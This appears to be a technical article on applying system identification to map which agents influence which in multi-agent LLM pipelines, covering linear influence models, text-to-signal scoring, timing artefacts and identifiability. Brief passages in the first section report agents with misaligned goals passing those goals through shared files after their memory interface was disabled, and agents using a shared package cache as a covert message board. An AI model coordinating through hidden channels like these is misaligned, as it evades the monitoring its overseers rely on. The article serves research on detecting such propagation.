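# System identification for mapping influence between agents in multi-agent LLM pipelines

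## Agents, communication graphs and influence

A multi-agent pipeline is a program that divides a job among several agents. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with a role, a context (the text it reads before it writes) and possibly tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. Agents exchange and criticise drafts, and often share a memory store or a folder of files. A mistake or a planted instruction can therefore spread from one agent to another, sometimes by a route the designers did not plan.

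System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Network reconstruction, a related field, is used to find which parts of a connected system act on which others. For a pipeline of agents, the goal of both is an influence graph, whose links show which agents' outputs change which other agents' behaviour, and how strongly.

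Safety researchers want influence maps because tests of single agents miss what happens between them. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that collusion and cascading failures "cannot be predicted by analyzing individual agents in isolation", and his definition of a multi-agent system includes agents that interact only by modifying a shared environment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *The Science of Agent Networks*, invites proposals on how attacks propagate between agents, on cascading failures, and on how group behaviour depends on who interacts with whom. According to the same call, several formal definitions of collective agency (a group of agents behaving like a single one) need "infeasibly many observations and interventions". Influence maps face a similar constraint, since every observation requires a run of the pipeline, which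 costs money.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

In a pipeline that writes software, for example, a planner reads the user's request and writes a plan. A coder reads the plan and writes the program. A reviewer reads the program and sends comments back to the planner, which revises the plan. A round is one step in which agents update, and a run is one execution of the whole pipeline.

Published systems differ mainly in which agents receive feedback. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) describes a planner, a coder and a tester as the typical architecture for code generation, with failure reports returning to the coder. In *Agents with Feelings?*, by Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), the planner writes one plan and receives no feedback, while the programmer and the reviewer have up to three rounds of revision. In the mathematics teams in *Beyond Division of Labor*,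 by Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), the reviewer can send failed work to the planner or to the agent that carried out the plan.

The communication graph is the declared record of whose output goes into whose context. *From Agents to Edges* (2026) defines it precisely. Each node is an agent and each arrow carries a message. An agent's incoming context consists of the messages from its immediate predecessors, joined in a fixed order. The agent samples its output from a distribution that depends on this context, its role instructions and its own information about the task. The graph has no cycles, so a pipeline with feedback fits the definition only if each agent gets a new node for each round, with an arrow running, for example, from the reviewer in round three to the planner in round four.

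Anyone with access to the code can read off the communication graph. It would be convenient if that were the end of the matter.

### Why the declared links do not settle it

Declared links between agents shape influence. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes debate experiments in which sparse links weakened the effect of supplied information, whether harmful or useful, while dense links strengthened it. But a link only delivers text to an agent, which may not use it.

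Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, ran a planner, an executor and a reviewer on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. All three agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind the 2026 frontier. When an evaluator confirmed that the reviewer's critique was useful, the team's next candidate answer changed 33.6% of the time. In a second design, where three peers discussed one shared candidate, the figure was 93.5%, although warnings in that design pointed to a real error less often. The two designs also differ in their approval rules and in who sees what, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap. An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the critique. The two thirds of cases in which the answer did not change are more telling, because they show that a team can receive a useful critique and still keep its answer.

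The opposite failure also occurs. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a handoff between two agents in which the receiver has its own evidence. It defines "substitution" as a case where the receiver would have answered correctly without the message but switches to the sender's particular wrong answer after reading it. Any claim of influence needs this comparison of the same receiver with and without the message, and a delivery log covers only the case with the message.

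An agent can also affect other agents by controlling what other information reaches them. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, an answer went to an external evaluator only if the reviewer agent approved it, and the evaluator's verdict and hint then went to all three agents. With gemma-4-31B, on 400 problems with at most six cycles each, the team corrected 19.8% of its wrong first answers. When the researchers kept every role prompt but submitted an answer in each cycle regardless of the reviewer, the share rose to 61.3%. This was one exploratory run with one model. The arrows between the agents were the same in both conditions, so a diagram of them would not have shown the difference.

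Agents can also influence each other through routes that the communication graph does not show. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store that the prompt presented to each as its own scratch space. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the system's communication graph has no links. Two of the four agents needed each other's results. In one run, one agent could work out that its number's digits sum to 34, the other that its own sum to 39, and both had to report the product, 1326. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents in the pair succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 runs with a shared store, and in none of 50 when each had a private store with the same interface.

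With gpt-6-astra, that route depended on the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Deleting it cut the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. An agent can also read an entry without being influenced by it. In the run with the digit sums, two other agents saved their answers to unrelated problems under the same name, and the second agent's answer overwrote the first's. The first agent read back 77, noted that the value was incorrect, and submitted its own answer, 52. An access log records that read the same way as the reads that produced 1326.

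Shared stores are only one such route. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents recommended songs one after another, up to 720 in a simulated world. They exchanged no messages and saw only how many recommendations each song had received so far. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds data passed through tools as another route. It also describes agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals, and some of them passed those goals on through shared files after the experimenters had disabled the memory interface. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount a case outside planned experiments, in which agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments used a shared package cache as a message board in July 2026.

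### System identification from the beginning

Control engineers have used the term system identification since Zadeh coined it in 1956. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes its core as a model, a way to estimate the model from data, and a way to validate it on other data. A model is any relationship between observed quantities that allows prediction. It can be an equation, a table or a graph.

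The remaining terms apply to agents with little change. An input enters the system from outside, such as a sentence the experimenter adds to the planner's context. An output is what the experimenter measures, such as a score for the coder's program. The state is whatever the system retains from its past that affects its future. For agents, this is the text in their contexts and in any shared memory. Noise is everything else that affects the output, including the randomness in a language model's choice of words. *System Identification* (Ljung, 2008) writes the output of a dynamic system at a given time as a function of all inputs and disturbances up to that time. The system is dynamic because its output depends on the past. For example, a comment in round two can still affect the code in round five.

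A system runs in open loop when its output never returns to its input, and in closed loop when it does. The planner of Ding and colleagues runs in open loop because it writes one plan and receives nothing back. The programmer and reviewer that follow it form a closed loop, so each agent's output can affect its own later input. If the programmer and reviewer both start to favour a certain database, a log of their messages may not show which of them influenced the other. One remedy is an injection, in which the experimenter changes one agent's input or output and therefore knows where the change began.

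Injections must vary enough to distinguish competing models, a property engineers call excitation. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a user's guide, warns that every model is an approximation affected by which aspects of the system the experiment excites. An experiment that plants only arithmetic errors in the plan gives little ground for predicting how the coder will respond to a planted security instruction. Ljung also warns that a good fit to the data used for estimation is unimpressive if the family of models was flexible.

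For a pipeline, the model should recover which links exist, how strong they are, and where they form loops.

### A linear model of the three agents

Suppose one number describes each agent's output in each round, for instance how strongly the text favours a particular software library compared with its usual level. Collect the numbers for round t in a list x(t). The simplest network model that keeps the past in view is

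x(t+1) = W x(t) + u(t) + e(t)

Here u(t) holds the injections, e(t) holds the noise, and W is a table of gains. A gain is the change in an agent's measured output per unit change in its input. The receiver's index comes first, so W_ij is the direct influence of agent j on agent i, meaning the effect that passes through no other measured agent.

Give the software pipeline some invented gains: 0.8 from planner to coder, 0.5 from coder to reviewer, 0.4 from reviewer back to planner.

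| Direct influence (W) | from planner | from coder | from reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on planner | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| on coder | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| on reviewer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If we ignore the noise and raise the planner's output by one unit for a single round, the coder's output rises by 0.8 one round later. The round after that, the reviewer's output rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The reviewer's comments then reach the planner, whose output rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The effect then goes around the loop again, raising the coder's output by 0.128, the reviewer's by 0.064 and the planner's by about 0.026.

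Each lap multiplies the disturbance by the loop gain, which is the product of the three gains, 0.16. Because the loop gain is below one, the disturbance dies out and each agent's responses have a finite sum. The planner's responses add up to 1 + 0.16 + 0.0256 + … = 1/(1 − 0.16), or about 1.19. The coder's sum is 0.8 times the planner's, or 0.95, and the reviewer's is 0.4 times the planner's, or 0.48.

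These sums are total influence, the effect of one agent on another over all routes, loops included. For the whole network at once, W gives the routes of one step, W multiplied by itself gives the routes of two steps, and so on, so that

T = I + W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the original pulse. In the example the formula yields:

| Total influence (T) | from planner | from coder | from reviewer |
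|---|---|---|---|
| on planner | 1.19 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| on coder | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| on reviewer | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.19 |

The planner and the reviewer have the same total influence on each other, 0.48, but the reviewer acts on the planner directly, while the planner reaches the reviewer only through the coder. An experimenter who injects a pulse at one agent, waits for the effects to die out and adds up the changes at another measures an entry of T, the matrix of total influence. A graph drawn from those entries would link every agent to every other, giving six links where the pipeline has three. The direct influences can be calculated from the whole of T as W = I − T⁻¹, but that requires an injection at each agent and a measurement of all of them. Timing also helps distinguish direct from indirect influence, since the reviewer does not respond until two rounds after a pulse at the planner.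 Short runs cut the sums off. A run that ends when the reviewer first responds gives 1, 0.8 and 0.4 for the planner, coder and reviewer, which leaves out the effect of the loop.

The distinction matters for stopping something from spreading between agents. If the planner reaches the reviewer only through the coder, a perfect filter on the plan that the coder reads protects both. But the planner might also keep notes in a shared file that the reviewer reads with a gain of 0.3. A unit pulse at the planner would then still produce a total response of 0.34 at the reviewer with the filter in place, about 70% of the response in the original pipeline with no filter.

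Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a nearly identical formula, (I − γP)⁻¹, with a matrix P taken from the communication graph alone and a factor γ of 0.9 that discounts longer routes. They compared a chain of twelve agents, a star of four agents with a judge, and a mesh of four agents, all running the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for twelve steps, with 100 trials per condition. The formula ranked the three layouts correctly for sensitivity to a perturbation, partly correctly for how fast the agents came to agree, and in reverse for accumulated error. It predicted the least amplification in the chain, which accumulated about 1.7 times the error of the other two. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to small errors that each agent adds independently, which a chain passes on and a star or mesh averages out. In the linear model above, such errors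 enter through e(t), and W alone does not predict their size. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three layouts are too few for a ranking to prove much in either direction. The larger problem is that P assigns link weights by convention, when an experiment would have to measure them.

W assumes that the system is linear, so that doubling an injection doubles the response, and that the gains stay the same from round to round. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) instead models a language model as a highly nonlinear system that draws each word fragment from a distribution computed from the preceding text, and a group of agents as a network of such systems. Under that model, W is at best a local approximation, good for modest changes around one kind of task and one set of prompts. A fitted gain also combines an agent's own responsiveness with the effect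 of the network's shape, which *ValueFlow* (2026) separates. Finally, a gain is an average. A value of 0.5 from coder to reviewer could mean that the reviewer shifts half as far as the coder every time, or that it shifts just as far in half of the runs and not at all in the rest. Both cases give the same W, but a filter that must catch every large shift would have a very different chance of success in each.

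## Turning agents' text into measurable signals

The linear model, with its table of gains W, needs one number per agent at each time step, but agents produce plans, code and comments whenever they finish writing them. An analyst has to choose how to turn the text into numbers and how to assign those numbers to time steps. Both choices affect which links between agents the analysis finds.

### From text to numbers

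The simplest case is a task with a fixed set of answers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms, using a benchmark of 42 diseases. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b, all much less capable than the best models of 2026. The researchers connected the agents in a ring and had them revise their answers over five rounds. In each round, every agent listed its five likeliest diseases with a probability for each, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities to sum to one.

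This signal picks up a change in confidence even when the agent's first choice stays the same. It misses anything the agent does beyond choosing an answer, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can shift an answer's value even when the agent reported the same probability for it. Suppose an agent gives its leading disease 0.45 in two successive rounds, but its five probabilities add up to 0.90 in the first round and 0.75 in the second. After rescaling, the leading disease rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

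A self-reported probability is also generated text, so a model can write 0.7 for an answer it would choose far less often than that if asked repeatedly. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities for its next token, or word fragment, can avoid this problem by using the probabilities it assigns to the listed answers. These depend on how the answers are worded, though, and if the agent reasons in writing first, they mostly reflect the conclusion of that one piece of reasoning. To check either measure, an experimenter can give the agent the same context many times and count how often it picks each answer.

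Researchers often score open-ended text with a judge, another language model that reads the output and rates it. In *ValueFlow*, each agent answers ten yes-or-no questions about a value such as equality. The judge rates from 0 to 10 how far each answer leans towards yes, and the researchers reverse the scores of negatively worded questions before averaging. A judge is practical for putting a plan, a program and a review on one scale, because the experimenter only has to describe the scale in a prompt.

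*ValueFlow* checked its judge more thoroughly than most papers do. It scored 1,120 question-answer pairs with 24 variants of the judge, which differed in the model (GPT-4o or Qwen3-8B), the randomness setting and the wording of the questions and answers. The variants' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median standard deviation across variants was 0.58 points, and the largest disagreements mostly involved constructions such as negations. On 224 pairs that two people also scored, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs and differed by 0.79 points on average.

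Those figures cover only the scoring of answers, and the choice of questions also adds error. The team ranked 56 values by how readily an agent absorbed them from its peers. Switching judges produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the original, while writing five new questions per value produced one that correlated at only 0.60. Five questions give a noisier average than ten, which probably explains part of the difference. In a separate check, crowd workers disagreed with the intended direction of about 13% of the sampled questions, and a question whose direction is wrong subtracts from the signal.

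Judge scores can also hit the end of their scale. *ValueFlow* planted a value in the planner's instructions in a three-agent writing pipeline and used a judge to score each agent's text from 1 to 7. The average scores were between 6.89 and 7.00 at all three stages, which the paper interprets as almost lossless transmission. But a drafter that exaggerated the planted value would also have scored 7.

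Embeddings are a cheaper option. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated groups of 30 agents debating climate change, vaccines or gun control over about ten time steps, and repeated one pairing of model and topic with groups of 60. The agents used small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4b) on communication graphs that the researchers generated. The stance score for each post was

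z = sim(post, text in favour) − sim(post, text against)

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The embedding model had special training in telling stances apart, since opposite opinions on one subject share much of their vocabulary.

The score places every post on a single line between two reference texts, but some posts do not fit on that line. One Qwen3 agent, for example, wrote that the real tragedy is the system and its loopholes rather than the gun, a view that people on either side could hold. Probine and colleagues examine the score's accuracy and its sensitivity to the reference texts. They assigned each agent one of five starting stances, from complete opposition to complete agreement, so one could also check whether the scores of the first posts at least follow that order.

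The crudest signal is a marker string, an arbitrary word or phrase that an experimenter plants in one agent's output and then searches for in the others'. If the string is unusual enough, a match is strong evidence that text passed between agents. Runs without the marker show how often matches occur by chance. But an agent can copy the marker without changing any of its decisions, and it can also drop the marker when it rewords a plan that it otherwise follows closely.

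Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, track a false claim instead of a neutral string. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output asserts it or relies on it. For example, if the claim is about which version of a library to use, a program written for that version counts even if it never repeats the claim. An agent that quotes the claim to reject it does not count. A string search would get both cases wrong. However, a person or model has to judge what an output relies on, which reintroduces judging errors.

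Adoption is either yes or no in a single run, so Xie and colleagues estimate its probability by averaging over tasks or random seeds. A precise estimate requires a fair number of runs, since even with 50 runs and a true probability of one half, the standard error is 7 percentage points.

### Putting the numbers on a clock

When agents update in synchronous rounds, the round number can serve as time. Each of Pokharel and Dantu's agents saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's answer from the previous round. No influence could pass between agents within a round, so the order of cause and effect was clear.

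Agents that post whenever they are ready need different treatment. Probine and colleagues simulate this by having a randomly chosen agent post after each random wait. They divide time into bins and use the score of an agent's last post in each bin as its value. If an agent posted nothing in a bin, they carry its previous value forward. For bins before an agent's first post, they use the score of the prompt that assigned its stance.

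These rules lose a lot of information. If each agent averages one post per bin at random times, 37% of the values will be carried forward. An agent will post more than once in 26% of its bins, and only the last post is kept, even though other agents may have answered the earlier ones. The agents in this simulation also read up to ten posts drawn at random from all their neighbours' earlier posts, so an agent could respond to a post several bins old, while the fitted model uses only the neighbours' latest values.

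A carried value is a correct record of the last thing the agent published, but it may be out of date as an estimate of what the agent would write now, because new text may have entered the agent's context since.

Wide bins distort the estimate more. In the pipeline of planner, coder and reviewer with gains of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, each link takes one step. An analyst who keeps only the last value from every two steps will estimate W² instead of W, and one who keeps only the last value from every three steps will estimate W³.

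| Bin width | Links the fitted model shows |
|---|---|
| one step | planner → coder 0.80, coder → reviewer 0.50, reviewer → planner 0.40 |
| two steps | planner → reviewer 0.40, reviewer → coder 0.32, coder → planner 0.20 |
| three steps | none between agents; each agent affects only itself, with a gain of 0.16 |

Two-step bins reverse the apparent direction of the whole loop, and three-step bins make it disappear from the estimates, even with perfect measurements and unlimited data. With three-step bins, the agents' signals are still correlated within each bin, but that correlation doesn't show which agent influences which. Adding same-bin effects to the model does not easily fix this, because ordinary regression gives biased estimates of those effects when the agents form a loop.

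Bin width also changes how stubborn an agent appears. An agent that keeps 0.8 of its value from one minute to the next keeps only 0.64 over two minutes. Probine and colleagues therefore treat the size of their fitted self-weights as an artefact of the time scale.

### What measurement error does

Suppose agent A influences B with a gain of 0.8, B influences C with a gain of 0.5, and A has no other route to C. Let all three signals have a variance of 1. Now add noise with a variance of 0.5 to the measurement of B, and regress C on A and the measured B. The fitted direct effects, a for A and b for B, solve

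a + 0.8b = 0.4

0.8a + 1.5b = 0.5

The 0.8 is the covariance of A and B, and the right-hand sides are the covariances of C with A and with B. The 1.5 is the variance of the measured B, including the noise. The solution is a = 0.23 and b = 0.21. The regression gives A a direct effect that does not exist and estimates B's effect as 0.21 instead of 0.50. This happens because A contains information about the true B that the noisy measurement has lost, so the regression attributes part of B's effect to A.

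| Noise variance in B | Fitted direct effect of A on C | Fitted direct effect of B on C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

These are the values for an infinite sample, so more runs will not help, but better measurement will. Averaging ten scores with independent errors cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.05, which nearly removes the false effect. An analyst who knows the noise variance can also subtract it from the 1.5 and recover the true gains, so it is worth measuring how much repeated scores disagree. Neither method corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. In this example, the same noise on A alone or C alone would have left both estimates correct, so accuracy matters most for the agent in the middle.

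Measurement noise can also be mistaken for agent behaviour. Suppose a group of agents hold different stances, with a variance of 1, that never change, and each round's measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Regressing each agent's next measured value on its current one gives the current value a weight of 0.67 and the group average the other 0.33, so the agents appear to drift towards a shared opinion. Probine and colleagues found that a pull of this kind improved their models more than any other component, and they warn that the stance measure may cause part of it.

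### Where false links appear

Subramanian, Lamperski and Salapaka (2020) show in *Causal Structure Identification from Corrupt Data-Streams* which false links corrupt data can produce. The networks they study may be nonlinear and contain loops, provided that each output depends only on earlier outputs. They consider corruption such as noise, wrong timestamps, and lost measurements replaced by the previous value. The last of these has the same form as carrying a value forward. They infer a link from agent i to agent j when adding i's past to the past of j and all the other agents improves the prediction of j.

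With perfect data, and under mild conditions, this test finds exactly the true links. With corrupted data it can also report a link from i to j if some route joins them in the true graph, following arrows in either direction, and the route meets three conditions:

- If j's signal is accurate, the last arrow on the route points into j.
- Every agent between i and j has a corrupted signal, unless both neighbouring arrows on the route point into it.
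- If both arrows point into an agent whose signal is accurate, the next agent on the route has a corrupted signal.

Under somewhat stronger assumptions, all of these links do appear. So a false link can point into an accurately measured agent only if one of that agent's true sources has a corrupted signal. In the chain from A to B to C with a noisy B, the rule allows a false link from A to C and another from C back to B. In the loop of planner, coder and reviewer, a corrupted coder signal adds false links from planner to reviewer and from reviewer to coder. The map then shows five of the six possible links, although the pipeline has only three.

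In one simulation, signals 1 and 3 were independent and both drove signal 2. Half of the time, the record of signal 3 showed its value from two steps earlier. With 10,000 time steps per trial, the analysis found two links that did not exist, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. It found them because the past of signals 1 and 2 helped to predict the faulty record of signal 3. If signal 2 was on after signal 1 had been off, signal 3 had probably been on, and its record might still show that value later.

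A companion paper, *Network Structure Identification from Corrupt Data Streams* (2020), covers a method for linear systems that finds links without directions. With clean data, the method recovers a graph that links agents if one influences the other or if both influence the same third agent. Corrupted data can add a false link between two agents if some path in that graph connects them and every agent between them on the path has a corrupted signal. In a chain of five agents, corrupting agent 2 falsely links 1 with 3. Corrupting agent 3 as well also links 2 with 4 and 1 with 4, but adds no links to agent 5. In a star, corrupting an outer agent adds no false links, but corrupting the hub can link all the outer agents to each other. An orchestrator that every other agent talks to is a hub, so its signal deserves the most care. If every agent in a cluster seems to influence every other, that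 is a reason to recheck the measurements inside the cluster.

Both papers assume that errors at different agents are independent. Using a single judge to score every agent may break that assumption. If the judge misreads the same negation in the plan and in the coder's comments, both scores will be wrong and the two agents will look linked. Rescoring a sample with a different judge would help expose these shared errors.

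### What to log

An analyst can compute scores and bins from a full log at any time, but cannot recover the text or the order of events from binned scores. The log should therefore keep:

- for each model call, the agent, the model version and settings, a sequence number, and the start and end times;
- the exact context, with an identifier for every message, file version and memory entry in it;
- the full output, with token probabilities if the provider supplies them;
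- every read from and write to a shared store, including the value;
- for each score, the judge's model and prompt or the reference texts, any repeat scores, and a flag for values carried forward.

Xie and colleagues build their communication graph from records of how messages were routed or what each context included. These records are also better evidence of order than timestamps. If a coder agent starts a single model call at 10:01 and finishes at 10:09, a reviewer's comment from 10:05 cannot have affected that output. In a log that keeps only finishing times, the comment would come before the output and so appear to be a possible influence on it.

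## When a network can be recovered from its inputs and outputs

An experimenter might know exactly how every agent responds to an injection, with no judge errors or missing rounds, and still be unable to tell which agent passed the effect to which. Engineers call a network identifiable if ideal, noise-free data of a stated kind determine it uniquely. Whether a pipeline's influence graph is identifiable depends on where the injections go, which agents the experimenter measures, and what the experimenter already knows about the links.

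### Splitting a response into links

Gonçalves and Warnick, in *Dynamical Structure Functions for the Estimation of LTI Networks with Limited Information*, describe a way to write down a linear, time-invariant (LTI) network when some of its variables are hidden. Their model is

Y = QY + PU

Y lists the measured signals, one per agent, and U lists the injections. Q_ij is the direct influence of agent j on agent i, and the diagonal of Q is zero. P_ij describes how injection j enters agent i.

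The entries are transfer functions, which describe the timing of an effect as well as its strength. If d stands for a delay of one round, an entry of 0.8d means that the receiver's output moves by 0.8 times the sender's value one round earlier. In the pipeline of planner, coder and reviewer, Q has three nonzero entries: 0.8d from planner to coder, 0.5d from coder to reviewer and 0.4d from reviewer to planner. If we measure each injection by the shift it causes in the injected agent's own output, P is the identity matrix.

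Direct influence in this sense includes influence that passes through anything hidden. To obtain Q, Gonçalves and Warnick solve the equations for the hidden variables and substitute the result into the equations for the measured ones. Suppose the planner also saves notes in an unlogged file, which follows the planner's output with a gain of 0.6, and the coder reads the file with a gain of 0.5. The notes equal 0.6d times the planner's signal, so the coder receives that signal multiplied by 0.8d + 0.5d × 0.6d = 0.8d + 0.3d². The second term is the file's effect. Q also includes the effect of an agent's own memory. If the coder keeps half of its value from each round to the next, the entry 0.8d becomes 0.8d/(1 − 0.5d) = 0.8d + 0.4d² + 0.2d³ + …, whose coefficients add up to 1.6.

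The links in Q therefore depend on which agents the experimenter measures. If the experimenter does not log the coder's output, Q has a direct link of 0.4d² from the planner to the reviewer. Chetty and Warnick (2014), in *Meanings and Applications of Structure in Networks of Dynamic Systems*, accordingly treat structure as a property of a mathematical model, not of the system itself. They also note that Q is easier to learn from data than a full wiring diagram because it can leave unspecified whether two links run through the same hidden variable.

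### Why the responses alone do not determine the links

Injections let an experimenter estimate G, the table of transfer functions from each injection to each agent's response, so that Y = GU. Moving QY to the left-hand side of the model gives (I − Q)Y = PU, and so

G = (I − Q)⁻¹P

In the running example, setting d to 1 adds up each response over all rounds, which turns G into the total influence matrix, T = (I − W)⁻¹.

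The formula gives one G for each pair of Q and P, but many pairs give the same G. For any Q with zeros on its diagonal and a delay on every link, setting P = (I − Q)G gives (I − Q)⁻¹P = G. Every pattern of links can therefore reproduce the measured responses exactly, as long as the injections may enter wherever this P requires. With Q = 0 and P = G, for example, no agent influences any other, and each injection acts on every agent separately. Yuan, Stan and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal realization of the dynamical structure function*, warn that a fully decoupled network and a fully connected one can fit the same data equally well.

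With n measured agents and m injections, G gives nm equations. Q has n² − n unknown entries and P has nm, so there are n² − n more unknowns than equations, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. Extra runs make the entries of G more precise but add no equations.

### One injection per agent

The missing information must come from knowledge about Q or P. Gonçalves and Warnick prove that when nothing is known about Q and there are as many injections as measured agents, the network is recoverable if and only if each injection acts directly on one agent and no two act on the same agent. P is then diagonal, so n² − n of its entries are known to be zero, which matches the number of missing constraints.

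To find the links, let H be the inverse of G and multiply (I − Q)G = P by H on the right. This gives I − Q = PH. The diagonal of Q is zero, so 1 = P_ii H_ii, and for every other entry −Q_ij = P_ii H_ij. Therefore

P_ii = 1/H_ii and Q_ij = −P_ii H_ij = −H_ij/H_ii

The experimenter does not need to know how strongly each injection acts. If a sentence added to the coder's context moves the coder half as far as planned, all the responses to that injection are halved. The formula then gives 0.5 for that entry of P, and the links it recovers do not change.

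Now compare the pipeline, a chain whose end feeds back to its start, with a star in which the planner reaches the coder with a gain of 0.8 and the reviewer directly with a gain of 0.4. In the star the coder has no influence on the reviewer. The reviewer still acts on the planner with a gain of 0.4 in both networks. The total responses are:

| Injection at | Chain: planner, coder, reviewer | Star: planner, coder, reviewer |
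|---|---|---|
| planner | 1.19, 0.95, 0.48 | 1.19, 0.95, 0.48 |
| coder | 0.24, 1.19, 0.60 | 0, 1, 0 |
| reviewer | 0.48, 0.38, 1.19 | 0.48, 0.38, 1.19 |

Injecting at the planner or the reviewer cannot distinguish the two networks. Only the coder's row differs, and an experimenter who does not know the links cannot tell in advance that the coder is the agent to inject. With all three rows for the chain, the inverse has 1 on its diagonal, −0.8, −0.5 and −0.4 at the three real links, and 0 everywhere else.

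The condition on P is easy to break. Suppose the experimenter injects at the planner by adding a sentence to the user's request, but the reviewer also reads the request, and the sentence directly raises the reviewer's output by 0.2. If the experimenter treats P as diagonal, the formula gives a false link of 0.19 from planner to reviewer and underestimates the link from coder to reviewer as 0.46 instead of 0.50.

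Injections that act directly on several agents still allow the network to be recovered if the experimenter knows enough about how they enter. In an example from Chetty and Warnick, a two-node network has two inputs, and the first acts directly on both nodes. This gives six unknowns and only four equations. The network becomes recoverable once the experimenter knows two facts about the second input. It does not act directly on the first node, and it acts on the second node exactly as the first input acts on the first node, but with the opposite sign.

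### What timing adds

The totals in the table do not show the order of events. If every link takes one round, a single injection at the planner is enough to tell the two networks apart, because the reviewer responds one round sooner in the star.

But the star's link to the reviewer might run through a file that the planner writes in one round and the reviewer reads in the next. That link is 0.4d², and an injection at the planner now produces the same responses in both networks:

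- planner: 1/(1 − 0.16d³)
- coder: 0.8d/(1 − 0.16d³)
- reviewer: 0.4d²/(1 − 0.16d³)

The candidate networks agree in every round, so neither running the pipeline longer nor recording times more precisely will distinguish them. The hidden file can produce the same delay that the coder would have caused.

Assuming that no nodes are hidden can also lead an analyst to infer false links. In one of Gonçalves and Warnick's examples, an input drives node 1, node 1 and a hidden node influence each other, and the hidden node drives node 2. The measured signals oscillate. A two-variable model can produce those oscillations only if each variable influences the other, so an analyst who assumes the two measured nodes are the whole system will infer a false link from node 2 to node 1.

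Timing is more informative once injections at every agent have determined Q. Yuan and colleagues prove that the fastest part of each entry in Q comes only from links that bypass hidden variables. For agents that update in rounds, the term in d is the effect of a message read in the next round, while terms in higher powers of d come from hidden routes or the receiver's own memory. In the entry 0.8d + 0.3d², the 0.3d² term would be a reason to look for a hidden route, such as an unlogged file.

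Round-by-round data can also reveal links whose effects cancel out over time. Gonçalves and Warnick construct a network of three variables, all influencing each other, in which the direct link between the two measured variables is exactly offset in the long run by the route through the hidden one. Steady-state data therefore show no link. A pipeline would behave this way if a plan raised the coder's score by 0.3 in the next round and a saved note lowered it by 0.3 in the round after. The total effect would be zero, even though the planner changed the coder's output twice.

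### Deciding which links are real when the data are noisy

Any estimate of G contains errors, and inverting the estimate turns those errors into links. Suppose the experimenter measures the reviewer's total response to the planner as 0.60 instead of 0.48 and gets every other entry right. The formula then returns a false link of 0.12 from planner to reviewer. If every entry contains an error, the recovered network usually has every possible link, and the experimenter has to decide which to delete.

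*Robust Network Reconstruction in Polynomial Time* (Hayden, Yuan and Gonçalves, 2012) describes a method that starts from the fully connected network and repeatedly removes the link whose loss worsens the fit least. For three agents, this produces seven candidate networks, ranging from six links to none. The method then looks for the point where removing one more link makes the fit much worse. If the errors are small enough, the true pattern of links is guaranteed to be among the candidates, but how small depends on the true network, which the experimenter does not know.

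Hayden and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear networks with three measured nodes and up to three hidden ones. They generated 300 random systems for each of the 64 possible link patterns and gave the method three noisy steady-state estimates of G at a time. With an error variance of 0.001 (typical errors of about 3%), it chose the correct pattern about 90% of the time. An earlier method, which compared all 64 patterns and penalised extra links, chose correctly about 60% of the time. At a variance of 0.01 (errors of about 10%), the seven candidates still included the true pattern in about 90% of cases, while the earlier method picked it in only about 30%. Reporting all seven candidates is therefore safer than reporting a single network, and Hayden and colleagues advise considering the merits of each. Errors of 10% would be a good result for a pipeline, where even 50 runs can leave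 an adoption rate with a standard error of 14% of its value.

### Fewer injections or fewer measured agents

Prior knowledge can replace some of the experiments. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) considers networks in which every node is measured. Under mild conditions, such a network is identifiable if every node has its own injection or its own source of noise, uncorrelated with those at the other nodes. An agent's random word choices could therefore serve as its input if they are independent of the other agents' random choices. The paper separates this structural question from whether the signals in a particular experiment vary enough, since an injection at the right agent still fails if it never changes.

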